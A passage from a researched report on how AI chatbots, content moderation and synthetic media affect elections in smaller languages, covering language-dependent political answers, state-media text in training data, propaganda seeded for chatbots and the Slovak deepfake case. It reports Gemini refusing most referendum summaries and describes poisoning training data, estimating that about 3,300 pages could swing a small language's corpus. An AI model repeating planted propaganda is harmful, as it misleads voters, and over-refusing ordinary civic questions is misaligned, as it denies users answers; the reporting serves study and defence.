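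The language affected how readily Mistral approved proposals of any kind, rather than shifting it from right to left. In German, it rejected 78% of progressive proposals and 88% of conservative ones. The same may be true of Llama, which voted yes on nearly every proposal in Italian. The models' answers also didn't follow the real differences between German-speaking and French-speaking voters, though with 48 referendums the study could easily have missed a modest link. Poor knowledge of Romansh could explain Mistral's behaviour, but a shortage of text is unlikely to explain Llama's, because there is plenty of Italian online.

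The best models' consistency may be partly due to memorization. In German, GPT-5.4's votes matched the real outcome in 97.9% of cases, and a model that has memorized a referendum's result can give the same answer in any language. Barmettler found no significant drop in accuracy on referendums held after a model's release, but that check provides little evidence about a model as recent as GPT-5.4.

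The ninth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, refused 98% of the short German summaries but only 54% of the Romansh ones. A Romansh speaker would therefore have got more answers than a German speaker from Gemini and fewer from Mistral. With the full German booklet, Gemini's refusals fell to 13%.

Voters are more likely to ask a chatbot where a party stands than to ask it for a one-word vote. In *Polistemics*, Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash about parties' positions in the 2025 national elections in Germany and the Netherlands, and supplied a passage about each position. The models usually reported the passage faithfully. When they had to answer in English instead of German or Dutch, little changed except how much they softened the parties' language. In German, they softened some parties' language more than others', particularly that of the far-right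 AfD and the left-wing Die Linke, and these differences were smaller in English. The AI judges that assessed the answers disagreed more about softened language than about other signs of bias, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

The models did worse when the passage was missing. GPT-5.4 always declined to state the party's position. Claude and Qwen usually reported that they lacked evidence, but often answered from memory anyway. When they did, 93% of Claude's answers and 79% of Qwen's matched the party's real position. German parties are well documented, so both rates would probably be lower for Maltese or Estonian parties.

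### Do a model's politics change with the language?

Researchers have also given models political questionnaires designed for people, and the results seem to conflict. Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, used 239 statements from voting advice applications, websites that match voters with parties. They screened 15 models and kept the six whose answers stayed reasonably stable when the wording changed. Overall, the models' answers in English did not differ significantly from those in German, French, Spanish or Italian. One exception was environmental protection, which the models supported more in German, Spanish and Italian than in English.

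The team then trained two models to lean further left or right, using only English party manifestos. The models' answers shifted by almost the same amount in all five languages, which suggests that each model had one set of leanings across languages.

Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, ranked five models with the Political Compass, a 62-statement test with an economic and a social scale. Switching from English to Spanish or French reversed the order of four or five of the ten pairs of models, depending on the language and the scale. This broad pattern held with new translations of the test, but the size of individual shifts, and sometimes their direction, depended on the wording.

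The two findings are compatible because models can change order without moving far. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) compared 14 languages and found that changing the language often moved a model by 0.5 to 0.8 points on such a compass. The Political Compass scales run from −10 to 10. Two models half a point apart in English can therefore easily change order in Spanish. A claim about which chatbot is furthest left may be true in only one language, even if a voter who used both would hardly notice a difference.

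Levy Yeyati and colleagues point out that most voters have no way to notice when a chatbot's answers differ between languages, because they see only the answers in the language they use. Most outside scrutiny happens in English, so a company has the strongest reason to correct its English answers. This is an argument about incentives, since the researchers had no data on what companies spend on each language.

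### Kinder answers about governments that control the press

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots' answers favour those in power, as well as the left or right. They chose 37 countries that each contain at least 70% of the speakers of their main language, so each country's own media probably supply much of the text in that language. For each country, they put about 134 questions on its leaders and institutions to four models, once in English and once in the local language. They then translated the answers so that an AI judge could compare each pair in the same language and choose the more favourable one. A score of 50% means that the language made no difference.

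In countries with little press freedom, answers in the local language tended to be more favourable than those in English. In countries with the freest press, they were about as favourable as the English answers, or somewhat less so.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, but the pattern also appears in newer ones. Messing, who co-wrote the paper, repeated the audit with current models and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers in the local language. Press freedom accounts for about 79% of the variation between countries. The newer models include GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to the project's *Cross-National Audit* page. Unlike the original, the new analysis leaves out questions that a model refused. This matters little for GPT-5.5, which refused 2.5% of questions, but more for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which refused 33.6%.

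For a small democracy with a free press, such as Estonia, this is reassuring. An Estonian who asks about her government in Estonian is unlikely to get a more flattering answer than she would in English. The risk is greater where an elected government controls most of the media, because the chatbot may repeat the government's view to voters who are looking for an alternative.

The audit provides less evidence about voters who share a language with a larger, less free neighbour. Its 37 languages do not include Russian, presumably because so many Russian speakers live outside Russia. Yet many voters in Moldova, Latvia and Estonia speak Russian, and chatbots may draw on text from Russian state media when answering their questions. The evidence on this is mixed. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) compared how models judged rival countries in English, Russian, French and Chinese, and found only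 marginal differences. But Barmettler cites an earlier test by Urman and Makhortykh in which Bard, Google's chatbot before Gemini, refused to answer 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin asked in Russian and 19% of those asked in English.

Researchers have studied Chinese much more closely. In *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2026) asked eight models 39 survey questions about the leader of each of 197 countries, in English and Mandarin. The scores run from −1 (unfavourable) to 1 (favourable). Four of the models show the range of results:

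| Model | Authoritarian leaders, English | Authoritarian leaders, Mandarin | Democratic leaders, English | Democratic leaders, Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.03 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.15 | 0.05 | −0.01 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Ministral 8B | −0.21 | 0.28 | −0.02 | 0.31 |

Authoritarian leaders scored higher in Mandarin with all eight models, but democratic leaders also scored higher with six of them, so part of the effect is that the models were more positive about everyone. Democratic leaders still scored higher than authoritarian ones on average in both languages with every model, though the gap shrank in six models and grew slightly in Gemini and Grok. The researchers suggest that state-aligned text or translation may explain the difference, but they did not test either explanation.

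### Does state-controlled text cause the difference?

Waight and colleagues tested one possible cause, using China as their main case. They argue that governments that control the media fill the web with free, repetitive text, AI companies collect it for training, and the models then reproduce its views, especially in the language of that text.

There is strong evidence that Chinese state media text appears in public training data. Researchers compared about 700,000 articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected with the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of training text. About 3.1 million CulturaX documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with the articles, roughly 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from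 a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of the copies.

AI companies don't publish their training data, so the team looked for traces of these articles in commercial models. They gave each model the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from the state articles and checked whether it could supply the rest. The models completed 3% to almost 10% of the phrases, which suggests that those phrases were in their training data.

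In the third step, an experiment, the researchers trained copies of Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model whose training data contained very little Chinese, on three kinds of Chinese text: scripted news, other news from state-controlled media on similar topics, and ordinary web pages. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, a copy gave a more favourable answer about China than the original model almost 80% of the time. The other texts also made answers more favourable, but less so. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the copy trained on all the scripted news called China a democratic country.

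This shows that state-written text can change a model's answers, but not how much of the difference in GPT or Claude comes from such text. The scripted news came late in the experimental model's training, when new material tends to have more influence, and commercial developers add further training of their own. Ordinary Chinese web pages also shifted the answers, so some of the effect may come from how people write about their own country rather than from the state's scripts.

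Instructions and safety training may also explain the differences. *Do language models favor their home countries?* (Chang, Weener and colleagues, 2025) compared models' ratings of world leaders in March 2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping higher than its Western rivals did, especially in simplified Chinese. Its written reasoning mentioned a need to avoid commenting on his domestic policies, which looks more like a rule from the developer than a habit learned from newspapers. But GPT-4o's ratings also varied between English and Chinese, and Chinese law doesn't govern how OpenAI trains its models. Training text and developers' rules probably both contribute, to different degrees in different models.

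Outside China, the evidence is a correlation. Countries with little press freedom differ from freer ones in many other ways, including wealth and the amount of text online. Waight and colleagues ruled out some alternatives. The pattern did not appear when the questions were about the United States or China, so speakers of these languages were not getting kinder answers about every country. The pattern held when the researchers used Spanish or Chinese for comparison instead of English. But they did not trace state-written text through training data in the other countries as they had for China. Their explanation is plausible for Turkey or Vietnam, but they have demonstrated its separate steps only for Chinese.

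In the experiment, training on scripted news in simplified Chinese also made answers in traditional Chinese, the script Taiwan uses, more favourable to Beijing. Taiwan's press is free, but that may not fully protect its voters if models learn from the much larger body of text written in mainland China.

### Seeding the web with propaganda for chatbots

Waight and colleagues think the influence they found has so far been unintentional, but someone could publish text mainly so that chatbots will repeat it. A developer may collect the text for training, in which case it can affect answers for as long as the model is in use. A chatbot may also find the text in a web search and use it immediately.

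The best-known network suspected of publishing for chatbots rather than people is Pravda, a group of websites that republishes pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. Researchers became suspicious because the sites attract few human readers. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. Some of the questions were neutral, but others assumed the false claim was true or asked for an article promoting it.

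Alyukov and colleagues found much less in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* (2025). In their test of four chatbots, 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the Pravda network's sites. These references appeared mostly when reliable outlets had written little or nothing about the claim. The researchers therefore blamed missing information more than successful manipulation. If a chatbot searches for a rumour and finds it only on the network's pages, it may cite them even if nobody planned this.

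The two explanations are hard to separate in practice, because a propagandist who wants chatbots to repeat a story has good reason to choose one that reliable outlets have ignored. If missing information is the main problem, voters who use smaller languages are probably more exposed than the overall figures suggest, because a chatbot's search will find fewer articles that contradict a false story.

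Smaller languages may also be easier to influence through training data. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have most influence when it publishes a lot of text, repeats the same phrases, and writes in a language that is scarce in training data and used mainly in one country. Numbers show why scarcity matters. The 1.64% share in Chinese took about 3.1 million documents. In an invented language with 200,000 documents online, a propagandist could reach the same share with

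200,000 × 0.0164 / (1 − 0.0164) ≈ 3,300 pages.

A language model could write that many in a day. Developers remove duplicates and low-quality pages before training, which would catch the crudest attempts, but their filters may work less well in a language for which the developers have few examples of good text.

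## Do social media platforms protect smaller languages less?

Social media platforms usually employ fewer moderators for smaller languages, and their moderation software often works less well in those languages, but there are exceptions. In the second half of 2025, Meta reported one moderator for Maltese and three for Estonian across Facebook and Instagram, and X reported none for either. But YouTube had more moderators per Estonian speaker than per German speaker, and X had few moderators for some very large languages, including Spanish and Arabic. How much harmful content the platforms miss in each language matters more to voters than the number of moderators, but the platforms publish far less about it.

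### How a platform moderates a post

If someone posts a video in Estonian claiming that a party has been caught buying votes in Narva, software usually checks it first. One program transcribes the speech, and another scores the transcript for each kind of content the platform prohibits. If a score is very high, the platform may remove the video immediately. If it is borderline, the video goes to a human moderator. User reports may also send it there. Errors add up across these steps, because a classifier that works well in Estonian can still fail if the transcript has the party's name wrong.

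A moderator reviewing a video has to decide what the speaker means. Someone who knows Estonian but not Estonian politics may miss that a nickname refers to a particular candidate. If the speaker alleges vote-buying, even a good moderator can't tell from the video whether it happened, so the platform may pass the claim to a fact-checking organisation. That organisation needs reporters who can phone the election office in Narva.

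The platform can then label the video, show it to fewer people, remove it or suspend the account. It also searches for copies, so that one fact-check can cover thousands of posts. Copies are harder to find when AI has varied the wording, because the software has to recognise that two different Estonian sentences mean the same thing.

Human moderators never see most posts. *Trading nuance for scale* examined 439 million moderation decisions by eight large platforms and found that the platforms made the vast majority automatically and applied them uniformly across the EU. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, and Social Media Today reports that 94.1% of those removals involved no human review.

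### Moderators by language

The EU's Digital Services Act, or DSA, requires the largest platforms to report how many moderators they have for each official EU language. Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati's *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026), a study by a Danish government centre, compiled the figures for July to December 2025. These are some of them:

| Language | Meta | TikTok | X | YouTube |
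|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maltese | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Irish | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Latvian | 2 | 5 | 0 | 19 |
| Estonian | 3 | 4 | 0 | 11 |
| Slovenian | 13 | 23 | 0 | 14 |
| Slovak | 61 | 23 | 0 | 5 |
| Danish | 25 | 11 | 0 | 24 |
| Greek | 38 | 31 | 1 | 99 |
| Polish | 126 | 50 | 0 | 291 |
| German | 659 | 366 | 43 | 316 |
| Spanish | 2,961 | 336 | 36 | 533 |
| English | 308 | 1,321 | 1,088 | 3,543 |

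The English row is the least comparable. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, explain that Meta described all of its roughly 7,700 moderators as proficient in English, but that only 4% of them, the 308 in the table, work exclusively in it. X reported more moderators proficient in English than it has moderators in total. YouTube listed another 6,024 as "language-agnostic" without explaining what they do, though they may judge images or read translations. Meta's Spanish figure is high because many of those moderators also handle posts from Latin America.

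Platforms count a moderator towards a language if the moderator speaks it at an upper intermediate level, the fourth of six steps on the European scale. That may be enough to understand a news report but not a sarcastic comment about a minister. The Danish centre also points out that platforms can count one person under several languages, and that few platforms disclose whether their moderators work full-time or a few hours a month.

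Comparing moderators per speaker gives a different result. The table below divides the number of moderators by a rounded number of speakers in the EU.

| Language | Speakers (millions) | Meta, per million | TikTok, per million | YouTube, per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maltese | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Estonian | 1.1 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 10.0 |
| Slovak | 5 | 12.2 | 4.6 | 1.0 |
| Greek | 11 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 9.0 |
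| German | 90 | 7.3 | 4.1 | 3.5 |

YouTube has 29 times as many moderators for German as for Estonian, but almost three times as many per speaker for Estonian as for German. Slovak is the best covered of the five languages per speaker on Meta's platforms and the worst covered on YouTube apart from Maltese. A language's size therefore doesn't determine how well it is moderated, and a propagandist could find moderation weak for Slovak on one platform and for Estonian on another.

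Both measures are useful because moderation has a fixed cost as well as one that grows with the number of posts. Ninety million German speakers write far more than a million Estonian speakers, so German needs more moderators to give each post the same attention, and the per-speaker figure accounts for this. But a week has 168 hours however few people speak the language. A moderator who works 40 of them is on duty for

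40 / 168 ≈ 24%

of the week, so it takes at least five people, allowing for holidays, to have one always available. Meta's two Maltese moderators per million speakers are really one person, who sleeps. If a fake recording appears on the Friday night before a Sunday election, that person may not see it until Monday. For a small language, the raw count is probably the better guide to the worst case.

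*Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* found that, relative to the amount of content, YouTube assigns more moderators to most EU languages than to English. The exceptions are Spanish and Portuguese, probably because the company invests too little in Latin America. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) estimated that the moderators Twitter, now X, reported for late 2023 could review about 25% of hateful posts in German but only about 1% in Spanish, assuming they spent 31% of their effort on hate speech. If done promptly, that level of review would have meaningfully reduced people's exposure to hate in English, French and German, but barely reduced it in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. These estimates don't show how much hate speech the moderators actually removed.

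### Fewer moderators and more automation

Platforms have reduced their moderation teams since 2024. TikTok's number of EU moderators fell 41%, from 6,354 in the first half of 2024 to 3,738 in the first half of 2026, although the latest figure is slightly higher than the previous one. The Danish centre says the number of Danish-speaking moderators at TikTok fell from 27 in 2023 to 11. According to Social Media Today, Meta's EU total fell from about 7,700 to about 5,900 between its two most recent reports, and the company has outlined plans to replace human moderators with AI systems.

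Losing one moderator would shrink Meta's Estonian team by a third, but its German team by 0.15%. INACH, a network of groups that oppose online hate, published earlier Meta figures that listed six moderators for Estonian, four for Latvian and 56 for Croatian. By late 2025 each of these numbers had halved, though the number for Slovak had risen from 49 to 61. The rules for counting language skills became stricter when the EU standardised the reports, so part of the decline may be due to the change in counting rather than a loss of moderators.

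In 2024, TikTok stated that it had language capabilities for at least one official language of every EU country. This is accurate but easy to misread, because English is an official language of Malta and Ireland, and TikTok had no moderators for Maltese or Irish (Kroet, 2024). The coverage TikTok describes therefore applies to a Maltese voter's posts in English but not to those in Maltese.

X reports that before it launches a detection program, people review a sample of the program's decisions to check that it works. The company lists no moderators for Estonian, Slovak or Polish, so it presumably either checks decisions in those languages through translation or doesn't check them separately.

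Automated moderation may make up for a shortage of human reviewers in small languages. A company can't easily hire a dozen Maltese speakers, but it can run the same software at any hour in every language. The newest language models handle many smaller languages far better than the classifiers platforms used a few years ago, but they also cost more to run. A platform that receives millions of posts a day may use them only for doubtful cases picked out by a cheaper program. If that program can't process Maltese, it won't pass on the Maltese posts that the better model should check.

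### What the accuracy figures conceal

Platforms report high accuracy for their automated moderation, but accuracy is a poor measure when most posts are harmless. If 1% of posts break the rules, software that flags nothing is right 99% of the time. Recall, the share of harmful posts the software catches, is more informative. In the reports that Trujillo and colleagues examined, YouTube's software for user content had an accuracy of 98.9% and a recall of 0.15%, which would mean it caught 15 of every 10,000 harmful posts. That is hard to reconcile with the millions of videos and comments YouTube removes, so the company may have calculated recall in an unusual way. Facebook reported a recall of 52%, Instagram 73%, TikTok 94% and X 99%.

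The DSA requires these figures for each of the 24 official EU languages. Facebook and Instagram reported them for all 24 languages and X for seven, while TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead. Country figures don't distinguish Russian from Estonian in Estonia, or Maltese from English in Malta.

Even a complete set of recall figures would depend on how thoroughly each platform searched for the posts it missed. Measuring recall properly requires reading a random sample of posts in the language. If a company counts as missed only the posts that users later report, recall will appear excellent in a language whose speakers seldom report posts.

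The reports give equally little detail about political falsehoods. Meta recorded about 3.1 million moderation decisions a month in the category the Danish centre groups as misinformation and disinformation, which covers harm to elections and civic debate. TikTok recorded about 162,000. X and YouTube recorded none, though they may file such decisions under other headings. The centre found no breakdown by language for any of these decisions, so nobody outside the companies can calculate how many concerned posts in Greek.

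### Harmless posts removed and hateful ones missed

The best recent comparison of moderation errors across languages is Sabadin, Harding and Kingston's *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026). They argue that moderation software judges posts too much by their vocabulary, which makes it both remove harmless posts and miss harmful ones. The software can remove a post that quotes a slur in order to condemn it, yet miss one that politely suggests, without using any suspicious words, that a minority doesn't belong in the country.

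They tested five freely available systems in eleven languages with short sentences that native speakers had written or checked. The harmless sentences included counter-speech, negated insults and friendly swearing. The hateful ones contained no slurs or obvious insults. The table covers three of the systems: a list of offensive words and two AI models, Qwen3Guard 8B and PolyGuard.

| Language | Harmless flagged: word list | Qwen3Guard | PolyGuard | Hate missed: word list | Qwen3Guard | PolyGuard |
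|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 53% | 26% | 61% | 61% | 9% | 1% |
| Polish | 14% | 31% | 64% | 85% | 19% | 3% |
| Arabic | 4% | 29% | 69% | 100% | 63% | 16% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0% | 20% | 57% | 100% | 77% | 40% |

The word list detected nothing in the Hindi test sentences because its Hindi entries are in the Devanagari script and the sentences were in Latin letters, which many people use online. It therefore flagged no harmless Hindi sentences, and anyone who measured only wrongful removal would conclude that it treats Hindi best. PolyGuard flagged more harmless sentences in Arabic than in any other language, and also missed more hate in Arabic than in any language except Hindi.

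Sabadin and colleagues also measured how often each system gave a randomly chosen hateful sentence a higher score than a harmless one. Guessing would achieve 0.5. The small version of Qwen3Guard averaged 0.65 across nine languages, and the large version averaged 0.81. The larger model improved only from 0.55 to 0.59 in Arabic and stayed at 0.54 in Hindi, so both languages fell further behind the average. Native speakers scored 0.86 in Arabic and 0.92 in Hindi on a comparable measure, so the sentences were not too obscure to judge.

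The choice of threshold can also cause errors. Another of the five systems, a toxicity classifier, gave harmless French sentences a typical score of 0.03 and harmless Portuguese ones 0.83. With a threshold of 0.5 in every language, it flagged 58% of the harmless sentences in Portuguese and 42% in French, but missed 25% of the hateful ones in Portuguese and 54% in French. A platform could make these error rates more similar across languages by setting a separate threshold for each, provided it has enough labelled posts in each language to do so. But the classifier would still be little better than guessing at telling hateful sentences from harmless ones.

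The results call for some caution. None of the eleven languages has as little text as Maltese or Igbo, and the sentences concern hate speech, not false claims about candidates. The classifiers Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard were built to check requests to chatbots, not social media posts. All three researchers have ties to Tuteliq, a company that sells behaviour-based detection software, though they didn't test its products.

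Ranking languages by error rate can mislead, because some differences arise by chance. If a system makes errors on exactly 10% of posts in each of ten languages, and testers try 100 posts in each, the best and worst languages will differ by about 9 percentage points on average. With 400 posts in each, the expected difference is still 4.6 points. Some published gaps between languages may be no larger than these chance differences.

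Wrongful removal is common. In the second half of 2025, TikTok reversed 46% of the decisions that users appealed in the EU, Instagram 40% and Facebook 30%. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) counts almost 50 million reversals in two years. People mostly appeal when they think they are right, so the error rate for all decisions is probably much lower. But winning an appeal a week later does little for a campaign whose video was wrongly removed three days before a vote.

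### Moderation outside the EU

Most of the world's democracies have no equivalent of the DSA's figures by language. Much of what outsiders know about spending comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, disclosed in 2021. Based on those documents, the *New York Times* reported that Facebook devoted 87% of its budget for classifying misinformation to the United States, although North Americans made up about 10% of its daily users. Facebook replied that the figures were incomplete and left out its fact-checking partners, most of them outside the United States. *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (2020) noted that the company's hate speech detection worked in only 40 languages. These figures are too old to describe Meta's current coverage.

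*Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* found that the number of moderators relative to content differed sharply between companies. For the same amount of content, languages of the Global South had on average 55% as many moderators as English on YouTube and 7.5% as many on Twitter. Some had no moderators on Twitter, although they made up an average of 31% of tweets in countries where they are official languages.

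*Think Outside the Data* (2025) draws on interviews with 22 specialists who build language tools or harmful-content detectors for Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic and Quechua. The specialists described a shortage of data, but also obstacles that more data alone wouldn't remove. Large companies don't share users' posts, so local developers can't train on them, and the companies invest little in markets that earn them little.

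The specialists also objected that standard methods suit English better than their own languages. In Swahili, "nitampigia kura" means "I will vote for her" and "hatutampigia kura" means "we will not vote for her". The verb contains the subject, tense, object and negation, so a filter that looks for one form can miss dozens of others. In North Africa, people often mix Arabic with French and write it in Latin letters, with numerals for some sounds. Software that first sorts posts by language may send such a post to the wrong classifier, or to none. A human moderator from Cairo may not fully understand the post, though a company could count the moderator as an Arabic speaker.

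The interviews explain why detectors fail in these languages but don't measure how often. Most of the specialists worked outside the big platforms, so they couldn't see the companies' internal systems. Evidence of the consequences comes from later investigations. Sabadin and colleagues cite an assessment commissioned by Facebook, which concluded that before 2018 the company had done too little to stop people from using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar. They also cite Amnesty International's finding that Meta failed to respond properly to posts against Tigrayans during the war in northern Ethiopia. In both cases, language was one of several weaknesses. Another was that Facebook's algorithms promoted inflammatory posts.

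### Fact-checkers and volunteers

Moderators who can't tell whether a claim is true depend on fact-checkers, whose funding became less secure in 2025. In January, Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and replace it with Community Notes, which are written by users. Its worldwide programme had paid more than 90 organisations working in over 60 languages, and was a main source of income for some small organisations. The American government also dismantled its aid agency, USAID, which had funded independent media in many poorer democracies.

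Meta has kept the programme in the EU so far, but Meta (2026) writes in its report on disinformation for the second half of 2025 that it continues "to evaluate the applicability of these practices" in view of the January announcement. It has also asked its Oversight Board, an independent panel that reviews its decisions, for advice on extending Community Notes to other countries, and the board accepted the request, according to Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*. This uncertainty could make it hard for a fact-checking group with four employees to hire a fifth before an election. TikTok (2025) says it has kept investing in fact-checking.

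Community Notes could in principle suit small languages, because volunteers live everywhere and cost nothing. X publishes a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Its software predicts how a user will rate a note as

average + user's leniency + note's quality + (user's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

The last term absorbs the support a note gets from people who share its viewpoint. If a note by a government supporter pleases only other government supporters, the software attributes their ratings to viewpoint and gives the note little credit for quality. A note appears only if its quality score is high enough, and the software keeps the score close to zero as a precaution when there are few ratings, so a good note in a small language may never appear. If nearly all the raters support one party, the software has too few ratings from opponents to tell quality from partisanship.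 *Two Fault Lines* (2026) examines Greek posts because the pool of raters may be too small even if it is politically balanced.

Participation varies greatly by language. The study *Community Notes* (2025) compared languages by how many people write notes, how often raters find them helpful and how often the notes cite professional fact-checkers. It concludes that a community of volunteers takes time to develop, and that time alone isn't enough. Where few people take part, the system may not protect against misinformation. Volunteers also need sources to cite, so notes may get worse in a country whose only fact-checking group closes.

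Fact-checking groups in large countries can work together. EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026) reports that an alliance called Comprobado worked on Spain's general election of November 2026. If a country has only one fact-checking group, that group has nobody at home to share the work with, though groups in neighbouring countries can help with foreign stories that circulate in several languages.

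### Tools that detect AI text and cloned voices

Detectors of AI-written text often use a language model to estimate how predictable each word is, because AI tends to choose more predictable words than people do. A model trained on little Estonian will rate even ordinary Estonian as unpredictable, so its estimates will be worse at distinguishing human text from AI text. Other detectors are trained on labelled examples, which are scarce in small languages and go out of date when a new model appears. Short posts contain little text for any detector to analyse.

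Detectors can also mislabel simple writing as AI-written. In 2023, Liang and colleagues at Stanford University found that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of English exam essays by non-native speakers, but few essays by American pupils. Those detectors are old, but the result is a reason for caution about using detectors in countries where many people discuss politics in a second language.

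A modest rise in false alarms makes a detector much less useful. Suppose 50 of 1,000 posts are AI-written and a detector catches 40 of them. If it also flags 2% of the 950 human posts, there are 19 false alarms, and 68% of the flagged posts are AI-written. If the false alarm rate in a smaller language is 10%, there are 95 false alarms, and only 30% of the flagged posts are AI-written. An election official who accused someone on that basis would usually be wrong. Even a correct result wouldn't prove deception, since many people use AI to translate or to fix their spelling.

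Detectors of cloned voices look for traces that the cloning software leaves in the sound, some of which are the same in any language. But developers have trained and tested many detectors mainly on English recordings, so the tools can be less accurate with an unfamiliar language or accent. Background noise and compression by messaging apps can also hide the traces. Before relying on a result for a Maltese clip, a fact-checker would want to know how the tool performs on genuine and cloned clips of politicians speaking Maltese, recorded by phone and forwarded several times. For most small languages, testers would first have to assemble a set of such clips.

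Labels that software attaches when it creates a file work equally well in Maltese and English. TikTok reads one type, Content Credentials, and automatically labelled about 5.5 million AI-generated videos in the first half of 2025, while creators labelled 8.7 million themselves. A forger can evade this kind of labelling by using software that adds no label, or by playing the clip aloud and recording it again.

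Access to detection tools is also uneven. Some detectors are free to download, but someone has to install them and interpret the results, and commercial services charge for access. In 2025, Google began offering journalists and researchers a detector for its SynthID watermark, but it recognises only content from models that add the mark. WITNESS, a human rights organisation, runs a service that lets fact-checkers send suspicious clips to forensic specialists. This probably helps small newsrooms more than a tool that returns a percentage, but the specialists may need days, and they have only hours when a clip is released on the eve of an election.

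Platforms have the original uploads and account histories, so they are better placed than anyone else to find AI-made content, but their public records don't show how often they find it, in any language. The EU's database of moderation decisions has a category for synthetic media, but Trujillo and colleagues found that TikTok never used it in the second half of 2025, while X put almost all of its roughly 218,000 entries there.

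## What has synthetic content done in non-English campaigns?

AI-made campaign content has reached millions of voters outside the English-speaking world since 2023, but none of the best-documented cases offers good evidence that it changed who won. The most famous case is a faked recording that an unknown person released in Slovakia two days before an election. The best-documented case is Hungary in 2026, where the governing party and its allies openly published AI videos, paid to promote many of them, and lost the election by almost 20 percentage points.

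### A faked recording in Slovakia

On 28 September 2023, two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election, a fake recording in Slovak began to spread online. In it, Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss with the journalist Monika Tódová how to rig the vote, partly by buying votes from the Roma minority. According to The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election*, the forger crudely joined pieces of other recordings and edited them with AI. When a fan sent Tódová the clip, she thought it was too silly for anyone to believe.

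Robert Barca of the news agency AFP, which checks facts for Meta in Slovakia, told The Dial that more than 100,000 people had seen the clip on Facebook and at least another 30,000 on Instagram. People also forwarded it with a transcript in chain emails, where no platform could label or remove it.

Šimečka and Tódová quickly denied that the recording was real, and AFP's fact-checkers found signs of AI manipulation. But the clip had appeared during the silence period before the vote, when Slovak rules prohibit the media from discussing the election. *Beyond the deepfake hype* (2024), a study of the case, describes this rule as a remnant of the era before social media. It restrained the newsrooms that could have exposed the clip but hardly affected the people sharing it. Meta's policy on manipulated media covered faked video but not faked audio, a gap that the company's Oversight Board criticised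 in February 2024.

Nobody has publicly established who made the recording. In *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax*, Kőváry Sólymos (2023) investigated where it first appeared and who spread it, but those people may not know who made it. In November 2024, Slovak police were preparing to investigate the recording for a third time.

Other fakes in the same campaign had known origins. The AI Incident Database records that Republika, a far-right party, cloned the voices of Šimečka and President Zuzana Čaputová for two videos attacking LGBTQ people. An extremist outlet with financial ties to the party also released a fake recording in which Čaputová endorsed a Republika candidate. *Slovakia's election deepfakes show how AI could be a danger* (Levine and Savoia, 2023) describes another clip that Republika posted, in which Šimečka seemed to announce a rise in the price of beer.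 Republika narrowly missed the 5% of votes it needed to enter parliament.

The argument that the election-rigging clip affected the result rests on polls. In *Synthetic Influence*, Demény, Krekó and colleagues (2026) note that two polls in the final week put Smer, the party of the pro-Russian politician Robert Fico, ahead of Progressive Slovakia by 0.5 and 1.5 points. Smer won by 22.9% to 18%, and they attribute the wider margin to the clip.

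The numbers make that hard to believe. About 3 million people voted. If Smer's real lead before the clip was 1 point, the clip has to explain another 3.9 points, or about 117,000 votes. A voter who switches from one party to the other changes the gap by two votes, so this would take

117,000 / 2 = 58,500 switchers,

or 45% of the 130,000 people in Barca's count, many of whom never intended to vote for Progressive Slovakia. The clip's real audience was larger, since Barca's figures leave out email and other platforms, but even the chatbots in the Polish experiment, which had people's full attention, moved far fewer of them than that.

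Exit polls suggest a simpler explanation, that pollsters were missing Smer voters for reasons unrelated to the clip. On election night, the exit polls put Progressive Slovakia ahead of Smer, even though respondents had already voted and had had two days to hear the clip.

*Beyond the deepfake hype* disputes the idea that deepfakes swung the election, and emphasises conditions that long predated the recording. Pro-Russian outlets had spent years promoting conspiracy theories, first about Covid-19 and then about Ukraine, and public trust in the Slovak media was at a historic low. These conditions explain how Fico could have won without a deepfake, but the recording may still have had a small effect, because an audience that already distrusts journalists may be readier to believe that one is helping to rig an election.

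### Candidates who seemed to withdraw

A fake video of a candidate withdrawing is easier to disprove than a fake recording of a private conversation, because the candidate can appear in public and say she is still running. But if the video comes out on polling day, her denial may not reach voters in time.

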